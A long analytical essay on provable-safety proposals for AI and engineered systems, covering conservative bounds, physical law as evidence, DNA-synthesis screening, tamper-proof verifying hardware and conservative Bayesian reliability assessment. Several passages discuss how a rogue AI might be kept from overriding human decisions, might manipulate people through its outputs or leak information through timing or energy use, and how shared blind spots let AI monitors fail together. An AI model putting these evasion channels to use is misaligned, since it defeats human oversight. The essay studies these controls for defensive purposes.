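They fitted a single number, the largest error. A tighter bound might vary with the robot's speed, load and battery charge, but it needs more data. According to a theorem by Campi and Garatti that Akella and colleagues rely on, a bound with d adjustable numbers fails to cover more than a fraction ε of cases with probability at most

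Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where N is the number of measurements and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. With one adjustable number, the 95 percent limit is the familiar 3/N. With three it is about 6.3/N, and with ten about 15.7/N.

The wheeled robot's bound was also very loose. It allowed an error of up to 0.198 (in metres and radians combined) in each 0.033-second step, during which the robot can drive less than a centimetre. If every error were that large and in the same direction, the robot would cross its 3.2-metre arena in about half a second, and no controller could be proved safe against that. Akella and colleagues instead ran simulations with errors drawn at random from within the bound, with every value equally likely. This gives up nondeterminism, because it assumes that the errors mostly cancel out. A wheel that keeps slipping the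 same way would violate this assumption without ever exceeding the bound.

Sangeerth and colleagues let their error bound vary with the robot's position and commands. The controller they designed with this bound had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, whereas the earlier controller had hit an obstacle 44 times from the same starting point. Their formal guarantee, which holds with a probability of 95.95 percent, applies to the average path. If half the runs drifted into a wall on the left and half into a wall on the right, the average path would still go down the middle. The simulations are better evidence about individual runs, but by the 3/n rule they exclude only collision rates above 0.3 percent.

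### Ways to do better than 3/n

Engineers commonly leave a margin between the worst value they have seen and the value they design for. How much protection they can expect from the margin depends on what they know about rare values. Suppose friction readings average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the engineers set the floor at 0.3, six standard deviations below the average. If friction follows a normal distribution, about one reading in a billion falls below the floor. If they assume nothing about the distribution's shape, the mean and standard deviation guarantee only that at most one reading in 37 falls below it.

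The evidence for the assumed shape comes mostly from ordinary floors. If one patch in 10,000 has oil on it and a friction of 0.1, the lower bound of 0.3 is wrong there, however regular the other readings are. A thousand random readings have a 90 percent chance of missing the oil.

Extreme-value theory uses the most extreme readings to estimate how often even more extreme ones occur. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of thousand-year floods from a century of records. Under fairly general conditions, if a reading passes a high threshold, the chance that it exceeds that threshold by at least y is approximately (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ describes how quickly extremes become rarer.

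Suppose one reading in a thousand is below 0.4, σ is 0.04, and the company wants to know how often friction is below 0.2. If ξ is −0.2, this never happens. If ξ is 0 (where the formula becomes e^(−y/σ)), it happens about 7 times in a million readings, and if ξ is 0.2, about 31 times. The company would need roughly a hundred readings below 0.4, or about 100,000 readings in total, to start telling these cases apart. That is far fewer than the 3/n bound would require for the rarest events. But the method assumes that the unseen extremes come from the same process as the seen ones, so it doesn't account for low friction caused by something different, such as a burst pipe.

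Some quantities have physical limits that we can establish without statistics. For example, a battery cannot release more energy than it holds. Friction cannot be negative, but that limit does not help a robot that has to move. No physical law limits tyre grip to 1 g, since Koopman and colleagues note that some materials have friction coefficients above 1.

Tests are more informative at the edge of the allowed range. The company could lay a test floor with a friction of 0.2 and send robots across it at 3.6 m/s, the highest speed the proof allows. If less friction always means a longer stop, a braking system that passes this test should also pass on every floor with more friction. Three hundred stops on the test floor are therefore much stronger evidence for the braking calculation than three hundred on dry concrete. But they provide no evidence that warehouse floors never have less friction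 than the test floor.

Koopman and colleagues combine such tests with a way to make conservative bounds restrict performance less. They divide driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as flat dry roads and icy hills, prove safety separately for each set, and physically test its worst case. The warehouse robot could similarly assume a friction of at least 0.4 in dry aisles and 0.05 near the loading dock on frosty days, so that it would slow down only where necessary. The remaining uncertainty is whether the robot has picked the right set of conditions. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem only to move the uncertainty elsewhere, but consider it easier to handle in this form. They object more strongly to calling a value the worst case when it is only probably the worst, which they say "simply buries the problem".

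### The dispute over DNA

The sharpest disagreement about conservative bounds concerns machines that make DNA to order. Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answers, argues that precisely predicting how a new virus will affect people would require simulating the virus and a complete human body over several years. Current simulations fall far short of this. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them much more complicated.

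Ammann argues that showing a virus cannot enter human cells is enough to guarantee that it will not infect people. She accepts that nobody could work out how many times an infected person will cough, but the guarantee does not require that prediction. A computer would pair each protein in the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. Each calculation covers a patch of membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair allows entry, the virus is harmless to people.

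The number of calculations is manageable. A coronavirus has about 30 proteins and human cells have roughly 3,000 kinds on their surfaces, so there are about 90,000 pairs to check. The test would reject some useful sequences, including gene therapies that have to enter cells to work. Ammann suggests allowing a dangerous protein only if researchers have an antibody that neutralises it. She concedes that all this is too hard for current technology.

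Ammann's reply is a good answer to the claim that proof requires simulating a body. Her bound still misses several dangers:

- Some viruses get in by attaching to something other than a protein. Influenza binds to sugars on the cell surface, so a search through pairs of proteins could overlook it.
- Entry can depend on more than two proteins. HIV normally attaches to one human protein, changes shape and then attaches to another, and a model of either pair alone might show no entry.
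- Toxins do not need a virus. Bacteria can make a poison from an inserted gene, and the poison can harm people without any viral protein entering their cells. Dalrymple and colleagues include toxic chemicals in their own specification for DNA screening.
- A virus that cannot infect people today may mutate into one that can, or may destroy crops or livestock.

The first two omissions make the bound unsound even for infection. The company running the machine could include sugars and larger groups of proteins, but the number of calculations would grow quickly. Any errors would also have to be on the side of caution, since one wrong "no entry" could let a dangerous virus through. Toxins require a different test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells.

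Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the original proposal with Max Tegmark, commented below Ammann's post that they had never meant to predict harm. They assumed that a biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. This bound is much more conservative, and proving it requires no biology. If the list is right, the bound covers toxins and influenza as well. The proof keeps a rogue AI system from overriding the board's decisions, but it doesn't improve them. A researcher who wants a new sequence must still wait for the board to judge its safety by some other means.

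### When a bound is too loose to help

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who said that verification had only moved the problem, also commented on Ammann's post. He called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be both feasible and tight enough to prove anything. He complained that advocates restrict the approach to well-understood, closed domains when arguing that it is feasible, but appeal to the dangers of advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important. He said he would love to see a demonstration that proved him wrong.

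In the grid example, a conservative bound can quickly become useless. Suppose a million households each have a 2-kilowatt kettle. A bound with no probabilities has to allow for all of them being switched on at once, which would draw 2,000 megawatts. If each kettle is on 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the total is almost always within 1 megawatt of 20. The cautious model would therefore require a hundred times as much spare capacity for kettles as the probabilistic one. But kettle use is not independent, because many people make tea at half-time in the same football match, so the probabilistic model is wrong just when the grid is under strain. The company would have to find a bound between 20 and 2,000 megawatts and justify it with records and an understanding of why people use their kettles at the same time.

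Ammann herself limits the approach to domains that scientists understand well and where chaotic behaviour does not dominate. She considers electricity grids suitable but not chatbots, and has doubts about anything that depends on what particular individuals do, unless their actions average out over a large population. This answers part of Hatfield-Dodds's objection, but it also supports his complaint about scope, because even a grid can depend on the actions of a single saboteur, which do not average out.

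Another commenter asked Ammann for a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A reader suggested assuming that an AI system cannot manipulate anyone with fewer than N bits of information, and then limiting what it can communicate. Ammann's post describes one way to do this, which is to require the system to prove that its answer is the only correct one. The system can then choose only whether to give that answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. However, nobody knows what value of N is safe, and the same reader pointed out that the system might also leak information through its response time or energy use. A limit of one bit per answer is also no use for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as drafting a letter.

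The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich raised a more general objection in a comment on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a post on the forum LessWrong. "Safety in an open world cannot be proved," he wrote, because the proof would require a system to measure the gaps in its knowledge perfectly. He considers random variation among familiar situations a solved problem, but he worries about novelty, such as a kangaroo on the road or a new kind of scooter. The car must detect that something is new in order to respond cautiously, and Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee that its internal representation of the scene will distinguish the new from the familiar.

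Taken literally, Dietterich's objection overstates what a bound requires. A car does not have to recognise a kangaroo if its model lets any object on the road move in any direction at up to 20 m/s. But if the car had to assume that every roadside object could jump out at that speed, it could hardly go anywhere. Koopman and colleagues similarly note that traffic would never move if drivers assumed that a child was waiting behind every parked car. The car also cannot apply the bound to an object it fails to detect, so Dietterich's objection is strongest for perception.

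*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* originally claimed that if all cars followed the rules, they would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. After a commenter objected, the post's author changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts, meteors and lightning. The author agreed that nobody can prove safety in an open world in general, but defended the narrower goal of a car that does not cause accidents. Another commenter doubted that a proven safety filter could make an unproven driving system safe, arguing that the filter would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. The author agreed that this was the hardest part.

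Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring its progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The author liked the idea and renamed the post accordingly. In a later talk, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) treated safety in an open world as continual redesign, in which engineers keep looking for near misses and for conditions outside those they designed for. On that view, the company should expect to lower its friction floor whenever it finds a surface more slippery than the floor assumes, and should treat each proof as valid only until then.

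## Physical law as a reason to trust a world model

Suppose the grid company owns a battery that holds 100 megawatt-hours and cannot be recharged during a storm. A safety proof might assume that the battery cannot supply 50 megawatts for more than two hours. By the 3/n rule, the company would need 300 million full discharges to show that the battery exceeds this limit at most once in a hundred million. No engineer would ask for that many tests, because a battery that exceeded the limit would be creating energy from nothing, and physicists have found no exception to the conservation of energy in falling weights, engines, chemical reactions or particle collisions.

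All of this is evidence about the company's battery, although none of it came from that battery. The 3/n rule counts only trials of the battery itself, but a physical law also lets us use evidence from everything else that obeys it. The law also rules out every way of exceeding the limit, including ways that nobody has thought of. This is the best answer to the sceptical argument that the number of trials needed to show that an event is rare grows in proportion to its rarity.

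A conservation law can also bound a system's behaviour over an unlimited period. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring, which obeys m d²x/dt² = −kx, where x is its distance from its rest position. Its energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx², which changes at the rate mv(dv/dt) + kxv = −kxv + kxv = 0. Since ½mv² is never negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). If k is 100 newtons per metre and the energy is at most half a joule, the weight will never move more than 10 centimetres from its rest position. We can establish this bound without simulating the weight's path, and friction only adds to the safety margin by reducing the energy.

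Energy bounds can be very loose, however. Conservation of energy alone would allow a 200-kilogram warehouse robot with a one-kilowatt-hour battery to reach about 190 metres per second. A bound is also reliable only if the model includes every source of energy. A lithium battery that catches fire can release more heat than its electrical capacity, because its materials burn in air. A model that counted only the electricity would set the bound on that heat too low, even though the fire violates no physical law.

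### Hardware that cannot disobey

Tegmark and Omohundro want to put limits of this kind on AI. In their proposal, a dangerous machine such as a military drone or a DNA synthesiser acts only after secure hardware has checked that the action complies with a formal rule. A processor built this way would be unable to run any program that came without a proof of compliance. They compare such a program to a perpetual motion machine, which the laws of physics make impossible.

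The comparison with energy conservation overstates how far a processor that refuses unproved programs can be trusted. No device can create energy, so nobody has to inspect one to check. But the processor refuses unproved programs only if the factory made it correctly and nobody has altered it since.

Several of the open problems that Tegmark and Omohundro list concern this. They want proofs that a device would detect every physically possible attack, perhaps with sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields, and would then erase its secret keys. They also describe a malicious chip that obeys every law of physics but has a hidden capacitor, which gains charge when a program uses a rare instruction and eventually lets an attacker in.

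The philosopher James Fetzer raised a similar worry about ordinary software, arguing that a proof about a program cannot guarantee anything about the physical computer that runs it. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, doubts this because E = mc² is also a mathematical theorem and has dramatic effects in the real world. He thinks Fetzer's argument applies only to people who claim that verification makes testing unnecessary. Paulson is right that mathematics can describe physical things very accurately, but E = mc² holds for all matter, while a claim that a chip adds correctly holds only if the chip is in good condition.

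One way to rely less on the chip is to use simpler physics. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes safety bounds that a device enforces physically, whatever its software is doing. For example, a fuse melts and breaks the circuit when the current is too high, so a proof that relies on the fuse needs no model of the controller's reasoning. The proof does need some assurance that nobody has replaced the fuse with something that won't melt.

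### Do physicists know all the relevant laws?

Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life. He means the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. Omohundro cites this argument to support the proposal.

Carroll contrasts the Core Theory with Newton's law of gravity. Nobody could tell in advance whether Newton's law would fail for strong gravity, as it does, or for very weak gravity, high speeds or antimatter. The Core Theory is a quantum field theory, so it comes with its own range of validity, which depends mainly on the energies of the particles involved. Whatever happens at much higher energies affects ordinary processes only through the values of the theory's constants, which physicists can measure. If the theory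 passes its tests within that range, there is good reason to trust it there even in untested situations.

The Core Theory could still be wrong about everyday life in two ways. The known particles might behave differently from what it predicts, but a difference large enough to matter would conflict with experiments and with the basic principles of such theories. There might also be unknown particles, but collisions of ordinary matter can produce any particle that interacts noticeably with it. Experiments would have revealed such a particle by now unless it is too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to affect everyday life.

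Omohundro puts the tested range at up to about 10^11 electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10. *Quantum Gravity at Low Energies* (2021) describes the common view that existing theories can describe every known phenomenon outside extremes such as black hole interiors and the very early universe.

Carroll does not claim to have a proof. His argument assumes quantum mechanics, relativity and a form of locality, and it relies on what the physicist Steven Weinberg called a "folk theorem" to get from these to a quantum field theory. Carroll also says it would be "ludicrous" to claim that we know the correct theory of higher levels, and that understanding atoms helps little with psychology or economics.

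Two very different ways of measuring the strength of electromagnetism also agree to about one part in a hundred million, as if two measurements of the distance from Boston to San Francisco differed by 4 centimetres. This agreement limits how wrong the theory can be where physicists have tested it, but it does not mean that the theory fails once in a hundred million uses. Omohundro would like a provable estimate of the probability that a law is false, though he doubts that the philosophical groundwork for one exists. The company can reasonably worry much less about the conservation of energy than about its own equipment, but it cannot quantify that confidence.

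### The dispute over freezing water

Knowing the laws helps the company only if someone can use them to build a model of a transformer. Omohundro defended this step in 2024, commenting on a LessWrong forum post by Andrew Dickson, the critic who argued that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating a human body. Omohundro wrote that each engineering discipline has its own models and grounds them in fundamental physics through experiments and formal arguments.

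A commenter who had no physics degree but read widely in the subject offered to bet against Carroll's claim. Another, who had worked on molecular simulations, sided with Omohundro. They went on to argue about why water freezes.

The simulation researcher held that a hypothetical computer with unlimited power could calculate the freezing point of water from the Standard Model alone. Gravity between molecules is far too weak to matter, and the weak nuclear force only causes certain radioactive decays. The strong force holds atomic nuclei together. Today's computers cannot simulate an oxygen nucleus from quarks, because it contains 16 protons and neutrons and they can handle only about two. But once physicists take the nuclei as given, they need only a theory of electrons, nuclei and light, and that theory has passed extraordinarily precise tests. Each further simplification, down to the equations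 for fluids and solids, loses some accuracy, but physicists know what they are leaving out and can add it back to check its effect.

The sceptic replied that in practice engineers make different simplifications for optical fibres, friction, fluids and semiconductors, and have no general method for getting from one level to the next. They usually rely on measurements at the level they care about, which often give smaller errors than a calculation from first principles. They also build in generous margins to cover the effects they cannot model. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze would not know that it forms exotic kinds of ice under pressure. If turbulence contradicted the Standard Model, nobody would notice, because nobody can calculate its predictions about turbulence.

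The last point is weaker than it looks, since Carroll's argument does not depend on anyone calculating turbulence. But the sceptic is right about engineering practice, as one of the researcher's own examples shows. For decades, the standard way to calculate a semiconductor's band gap, the energy an electron needs to start conducting, consistently gave answers that were too small. The researcher takes this as a sign of honesty, because physicists were evidently not adjusting their methods to get the right answer. But it also shows that a respected approximation can be wrong even when the fundamental theory is right.

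The researcher and the sceptic were largely answering different questions. The researcher was defending the laws of physics, and said they probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification. Omohundro, too, conceded that he does not think physicists can yet formally justify the step from quantum equations to the statistics of measurements, or from moving particles to the statistical theory of gases. He would add both as assumptions, because the evidence for them is very good, and watch for adversaries who might find a way to violate them.

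Adversaries are also a problem for the engineers' safety margins. Omohundro proposed translating the design rules for bridges into a formal language, so that anyone could check a proof that a new bridge follows them. The sceptic answered that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still make it collapse. An AI system that searches for designs satisfying the rules might find such a bridge even without any intent to make it collapse.

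### The law, the simplified model and the actual machine

A proof about a physical machine therefore requires confidence in the law, in the simplified model that engineers use, and in the claim that this particular machine and its surroundings meet the model's conditions. An overhead power line shows how different these are:

| What the proof relies on | For a power line | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
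| The law | Electromagnetism and conservation of energy | Physicists are mistaken about everyday conditions |
| The simplified model | Formulas for the wire's temperature and sag | The formulas assume that the whole wire is equally hot |
| The actual machine | This wire, its joints and the ground beneath it | A joint has corroded, or a tree has grown |

A wire that sags 6 metres in the middle between pylons 300 metres apart is only about 32 centimetres longer than a straight line between its ends. If a heavy current heats it by 50°C, it grows by nearly another 30 centimetres. Sag increases with the square root of the extra length, so the wire now hangs slightly more than 8 metres down. Engineers have correct formulas for this. Yet in August 2003, lines in Ohio carrying less than their rated current sagged into trees that nobody had cut back, which helped to start a blackout that affected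 about 50 million people.

If the chance of a fatal mistake is one in a trillion for the law, one in a million for the simplified model and one in a thousand for the actual machine, the guarantee has up to about a one in a thousand chance of failing. Being more certain about the law would make no practical difference to that figure.

The Rowhammer attack works because the simplified model of memory omits that one memory cell can disturb its neighbours. Omohundro suggests modelling the electromagnetism of the memory, finding every access pattern that causes these disturbances, and having AI rewrite programs to avoid those patterns. A more detailed physical model can plausibly solve a problem like this.

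Physics helps less with wear, manufacturing faults and tampering, because these change the machine that the model describes. Physical laws imply that joints corrode, but someone has to inspect a joint to know its condition. In March 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. One of the commenters asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would not lose power. No one can calculate this from basic physics, and a circuit diagram does not include generator failures. Omohundro answered that engineers cannot prevent physical failures in general but can bound their probability and limit the damage. But much of what engineers know about generator failure rates comes from running generators, so the company again needs trials for this part of the model.

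Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Checking every transistor might mean taking the machine apart, and giving inspectors that much access creates new security risks. Omohundro hopes that trustworthy records of how each component was made and maintained will help. The buyer would then depend on the sensors that produce those records, and Tegmark and Omohundro list reliable sensors as another open problem.

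### Missing initial data

A model also needs a starting state. Dickson argues that nobody can measure this state in enough detail for most serious AI threats, and complains that Dalrymple and colleagues mention the difficulty only in a footnote. He cites a Google project that finished mapping a millionth of a human brain in 2024. The map filled 1.4 petabytes, and people had to correct it by hand. A map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would fill 1.4 million petabytes.

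This is not always a problem. The bound for the weight on the spring requires only an upper limit on the energy. Dickson's objection is much stronger where small differences grow. If errors in the starting state double every day, measuring it a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten days. A proof about such a system needs some quantity that stays bounded even as the errors grow, as energy does for the spring. One commenter thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a neat simplification for a brain or a large neural network. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, but thought engineers could still prove that these systems stay within constraints.

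### Backups and shared mistakes

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the different sensors of a self-driving car, or several AI models that each look for malicious inputs, could back each other up. As with the protective relays, multiplying their failure rates is valid only if they fail independently.

Physics gives a reason to expect independence in the first case. One component can disturb another only through some physical connection, such as a shared power supply, heat or vibration. Engineers can look for these connections and remove them, or weaken them by moving the components apart. Radar waves are also much longer than the light a camera detects, so radar may still work in fog that blocks the camera's view. These physical facts are evidence of independence that does not come from counting joint failures, though they do not guarantee it.

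Components can share a design error even if nothing connects them while they are running. Two copies of a program on opposite sides of the world contain the same mistake, and two AI models that learned from similar data may as well. Suppose each of two detectors misses one attack in 10,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same attack about once in a hundred million. If just 1 percent of each detector's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss about one attack in a million, a hundred times as many. To keep the shared misses from exceeding the independent ones, the company would have to show that shared misses make up no more than one in 10,000 of each detector's misses, which it cannot do from physical law.

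### From sealed devices to markets

The argument from physics works best for simple devices that people have designed to be predictable and can seal off from their surroundings, such as a fuse or an isolated battery. Digital chips are a harder case, though manufacturers already work hard to make the physical circuit behave like the logical one. Omohundro says he and Tegmark mainly have such mundane uses in mind and are not proposing to detect bad thoughts in large neural networks.

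Even a well-defined engineering problem can depend on how people behave. In 2015 researchers published a formal verification of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots on how to avoid collisions. The motion of two aircraft is easy to model, but the proof assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to the advice and have no mechanical trouble.

Living things obey the same physical laws as fuses, but nobody can derive from those laws whether a new protein is harmful, which is why Ammann looked for a conservative bound on DNA instead. The problem is hard even without biology. In an example from the LessWrong discussion, a program might send a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. To rule this out, a proof would have to cover every server the program could reach. Someone could in principle read the code those servers run, but there is no equivalent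 for cells.

In economies and human behaviour, the harm an action does may have little to do with any quantity that physics conserves. Sending a false rumour takes very little energy, but it could start a run on a bank. Conservation of energy limits how long the company's battery can supply the grid, but it sets no useful limit on what electricity traders will do when they hear that the battery is nearly empty.

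## Combining prior confidence with failure-free trials

The grid company has good but incomplete reasons to trust its model. Well-tested physics supports part of it, pessimistic bounds cover some of the rest, and engineers have searched it for omissions. The company may also have a year or two of operation without a collapse. Neither kind of evidence alone can support a limit of 10^-8 collapses per hour, but an assessor can combine them using Bayes' theorem.

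Littlewood and Strigini used a weak prior that spread belief over all failure rates, so a period without failures gave only even odds of another equally long period without failures. An assessor who has checked a proof can reasonably start with substantial probability on a failure rate of exactly zero.

### The worst case after a clean record

Let q be the assessor's probability, before any trials, that the model is sound and the verified system therefore never fails. If the model is unsound, let p be the probability that the system fails on a given demand, where a demand is any occasion on which the system has to act correctly. The assessor makes no assumption about the value of p. Suppose also that demands are independent.

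A system that never fails is certain to survive n demands, while an unsound one survives them with probability (1 − p)^n. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of failure on the next demand after n successes is

(1 − q) p (1 − p)^n / [q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n].

To be cautious, the assessor picks the p that makes this largest. It isn't a high value, because a system that failed on one demand in ten would almost certainly have failed during the trials. It isn't a tiny value either, because such a system would hardly ever fail on the next demand. Dropping the second term in the denominator can only increase the fraction, which leaves (1 − q)/q times p(1 − p)^n. That product peaks at p = 1/(n + 1), where (1 − p)^n is close to 1/e, so its greatest value is about 1/(en). The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most about

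(1 − q)/(q e n), where e is 2.718.

If the assessor spreads belief over many values of p, the numerator becomes an average of p(1 − p)^n, which cannot exceed the peak. The bound therefore holds whatever the assessor believed about unsound systems.

With q = 0.99 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 4 × 10^-7. A uniform prior gives 1/(n + 2), or about 10^-4. An assessor with a uniform prior would need about 2.7 million failure-free demands to reach 4 × 10^-7 by testing alone.

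The table counts each hour of grid operation as one demand:

| q | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand after 10,000 successes | Failure-free hours needed for 10^-8 | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 × 10^-6 | 4.1 million | 470 years |
| 0.99 | 4 × 10^-7 | 370,000 | 42 years |
| 0.999 | 4 × 10^-8 | 37,000 | 4.2 years |
| 0.9999 | 4 × 10^-9 | 3,700 | 5 months |

Testing the controller directly would take about thirty thousand years, so this saves a great deal of time. The saving comes entirely from q. Doubling the length of the trial still only halves the bound, but reducing the doubt about the model by a factor of ten shortens the required trial by about the same factor.

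If the verifier proves only that the probability of failure per demand is below some small d, the assessor adds about d to the result, provided that nd is well below one.

### From the next hour to the whole lifetime

The 10^-8 in the table is an average over two possibilities. If q = 0.99 and the controller has run for 42 years without a collapse, then in the worst case the assessor is about 99.6 percent sure that it never fails, and assigns the remaining 0.4 percent to it failing about once every 42 years. A regulator who cares about expected harm in the coming hour can accept this, but 99.6 percent is too low for one who wants to be 99.9 percent sure that the failure rate is below 10^-8.

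The bound also weakens as the period it covers gets longer. With q = 0.99 and one year without a collapse, the worst-case chance of a collapse is 0.25 percent over the following year, 0.7 percent over the following ten years, and 1 percent over an unlimited future. The failure rate that produces the worst case is lower for longer periods, and a year's trial would be unlikely to detect it. Over an unlimited future, the assessor can guarantee only that the probability of the system never failing is at least q, which was already known before the trials began.

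Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that the worst prior has this simple form, with one lump of probability at zero and another at a single higher failure rate. They apply this result to a safety system in a fleet of cars. If the assessor starts out 50 percent confident that the system has no dangerous faults, then after a year without failure, the probability that the same fleet will get through another year without one is more than 80 percent. If the assessor starts out 90 percent confident, that probability is more than 95 percent.

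They also explain why q should not be used alone. An assessor who is 90 percent sure that an aircraft's software has no catastrophic fault could argue, in the regulation's terms, that no catastrophe is to be expected in the lifetime of that type of aircraft. But suppose that, in the other 10 percent of cases, the software would fail catastrophically on one flight in a hundred. Passengers on the first flight would then face a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. A fairly short failure-free trial rules out a risk that high, even though it comes nowhere near demonstrating a failure rate of 10^-9.

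Strigini and Povyakalo call it deceptively conservative to assume a uniform distribution for the failure probability of software that has faults. The assumption looks pessimistic because it implies that such software would be expected to fail half the time. But most of that pessimism is about systems that fail constantly, and a few successes rule those out. After 10,000 successes, the uniform assumption gives a chance of failure about 3,700 times lower than the worst case does for the same q.

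### Beliefs weaker than "it never fails"

This reasoning is called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few prior beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior distribution consistent with them, and reports the worst conclusion any of these distributions gives after the trials. Researchers at City University London developed it partly in response to the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor. Experts involved in the licensing had argued, roughly, that they were fairly confident the protection software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so it must be safe to claim a failure rate of one in 1,000.

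Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out when that argument succeeds. If the assessor has doubt x that the failure probability is below y, the worst case is that all the doubt falls on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then x + y − xy. To claim a failure probability of one in 1,000, the experts would have needed to be 99.91 percent confident that it was below one in 10,000.

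The first trials improve the claim quickly. An assessor who is 99 percent sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005 can claim a failure probability no lower than 0.0105 before testing, but can claim 0.00057 after 50 successes. Further successes add little, and no number of them can bring the claim below 0.0005, because the assessor has given no reason to think the system is better than that.

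Some belief in perfection removes this floor. In the next table, the assessor is always 99 percent sure that the failure probability is at most 0.0005, and the rows differ only in how much of that belief is in a system that never fails:

| Prior probability that the system never fails | Worst-case chance of failure after 1,000 successes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000504 |
| 0.1 | 0.000423 |
| 0.5 | 0.000189 |
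| 0.9 | 0.000032 |

Bishop and colleagues think that experts would also find belief in perfection easier to defend. An expert can say that a program is so simple, and the checks on it so thorough, that its developers may have got it completely right. It is much harder to justify saying that a program certainly has faults but fails less than once in a hundred million hours. A proof gives grounds for believing that a program has no faults, so formal verification is a natural source for q.

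In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) calculate how many miles self-driving cars must drive without a death to give 95 percent confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In the American data they used, human drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per hundred million miles. Hardly anyone would claim that self-driving cars are perfect, so they assume instead that a manufacturer aims for a fatality rate a hundred times lower than the human one. A standard calculation by the RAND Corporation, which ignores prior evidence, gives 275 million miles. The requirement falls to 69 million if the assessor was already 90 percent sure that the manufacturer had reached its goal, but rises to 476 million if the assessor was only 10 percent sure.

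The saving is modest because this is a claim about the failure rate itself, rather than about the next mile. By the same calculation, if the company were 90 percent sure that the grid's collapse rate was below 10^-10 per hour, it would need about 8,600 years without a collapse to be 95 percent sure that the rate was below 10^-8 per hour. How much prior confidence shortens a trial therefore depends on whether the trial is meant to support a claim about the failure rate or one about the next mile.

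Conservatism can also greatly increase the number of failure-free trials required. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared it with a uniform prior for an assessor who wants a 99 percent chance that software will handle its next 46 demands. The uniform prior requires 4,602 successes. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, divided at 10^-6 and 10^-4, and took the worst case consistent with them. This required 46,861 successes, about ten times as many. They warn that for very high reliability the result will depend strongly on the assessor's prior beliefs, so those beliefs need their own justification.

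### After a failure, or when trials are alike

A single failure shows that the system is not perfect, so q drops to zero. If the assessor has stated no other prior belief, the worst case is then a system that fails almost every time, and no later run of successes can restore any confidence. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength because it resembles engineering practice. When a product believed free of design faults fails, engineers withdraw it, find the cause and start a new argument.

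An assessor must have stated more in advance to recover from a failure. In Salako and Muhammad's comparison, the three ranges of failure rate are enough, and one failure raises the total number of demands required from 46,861 to 52,320.

The kind of failure can also affect how many failure-free trials are needed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that decides whether to allow or override a self-driving car's plans. It can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Suppose it makes its first mistake after about 9 × 10^11 correct decisions. An assessor who distinguishes the two kinds of mistake, and accepts that neither can be arbitrarily rare, needs about 10^13 further correct decisions to regain the lost confidence, about a thousand times as many as the same method requires without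 this distinction. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor practically never makes the kind of mistake that occurred, no number of further correct decisions will restore that confidence.

All these results depend on how strongly successive trials are correlated. Salako and Muhammad also modelled an assessor who doubts that successive decisions are independent. As successes accumulate, the worst-case confidence that the monitor errs less than once in a hundred decisions first rises and then falls towards zero, because a very long run without errors increasingly suggests easy conditions, such as a quiet stretch of road, in which even a poor monitor would do well.

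A perfect system passes every test, so failure-free trials can never lower the probability that the system is perfect. But an unsound controller could run for years without failing, then fail when an internal clock overflows or the electricity market changes its rules. If the assessor cannot rule that out, the worst-case chance of failure in the next hour is still 1 − q, as it was before the trials. The term 1/(en) applies only if the trials resemble future hours of operation.

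### A tested controller behind a simple gatekeeper

So far, a single system has had to provide both the proof and the record of failure-free trials. The Sizewell B reactor divided these tasks between two systems. Its main protection system ran about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor, and engineers could plausibly argue that its design had no faults. The reactor would fail to shut down in a dangerous event only if both systems failed.

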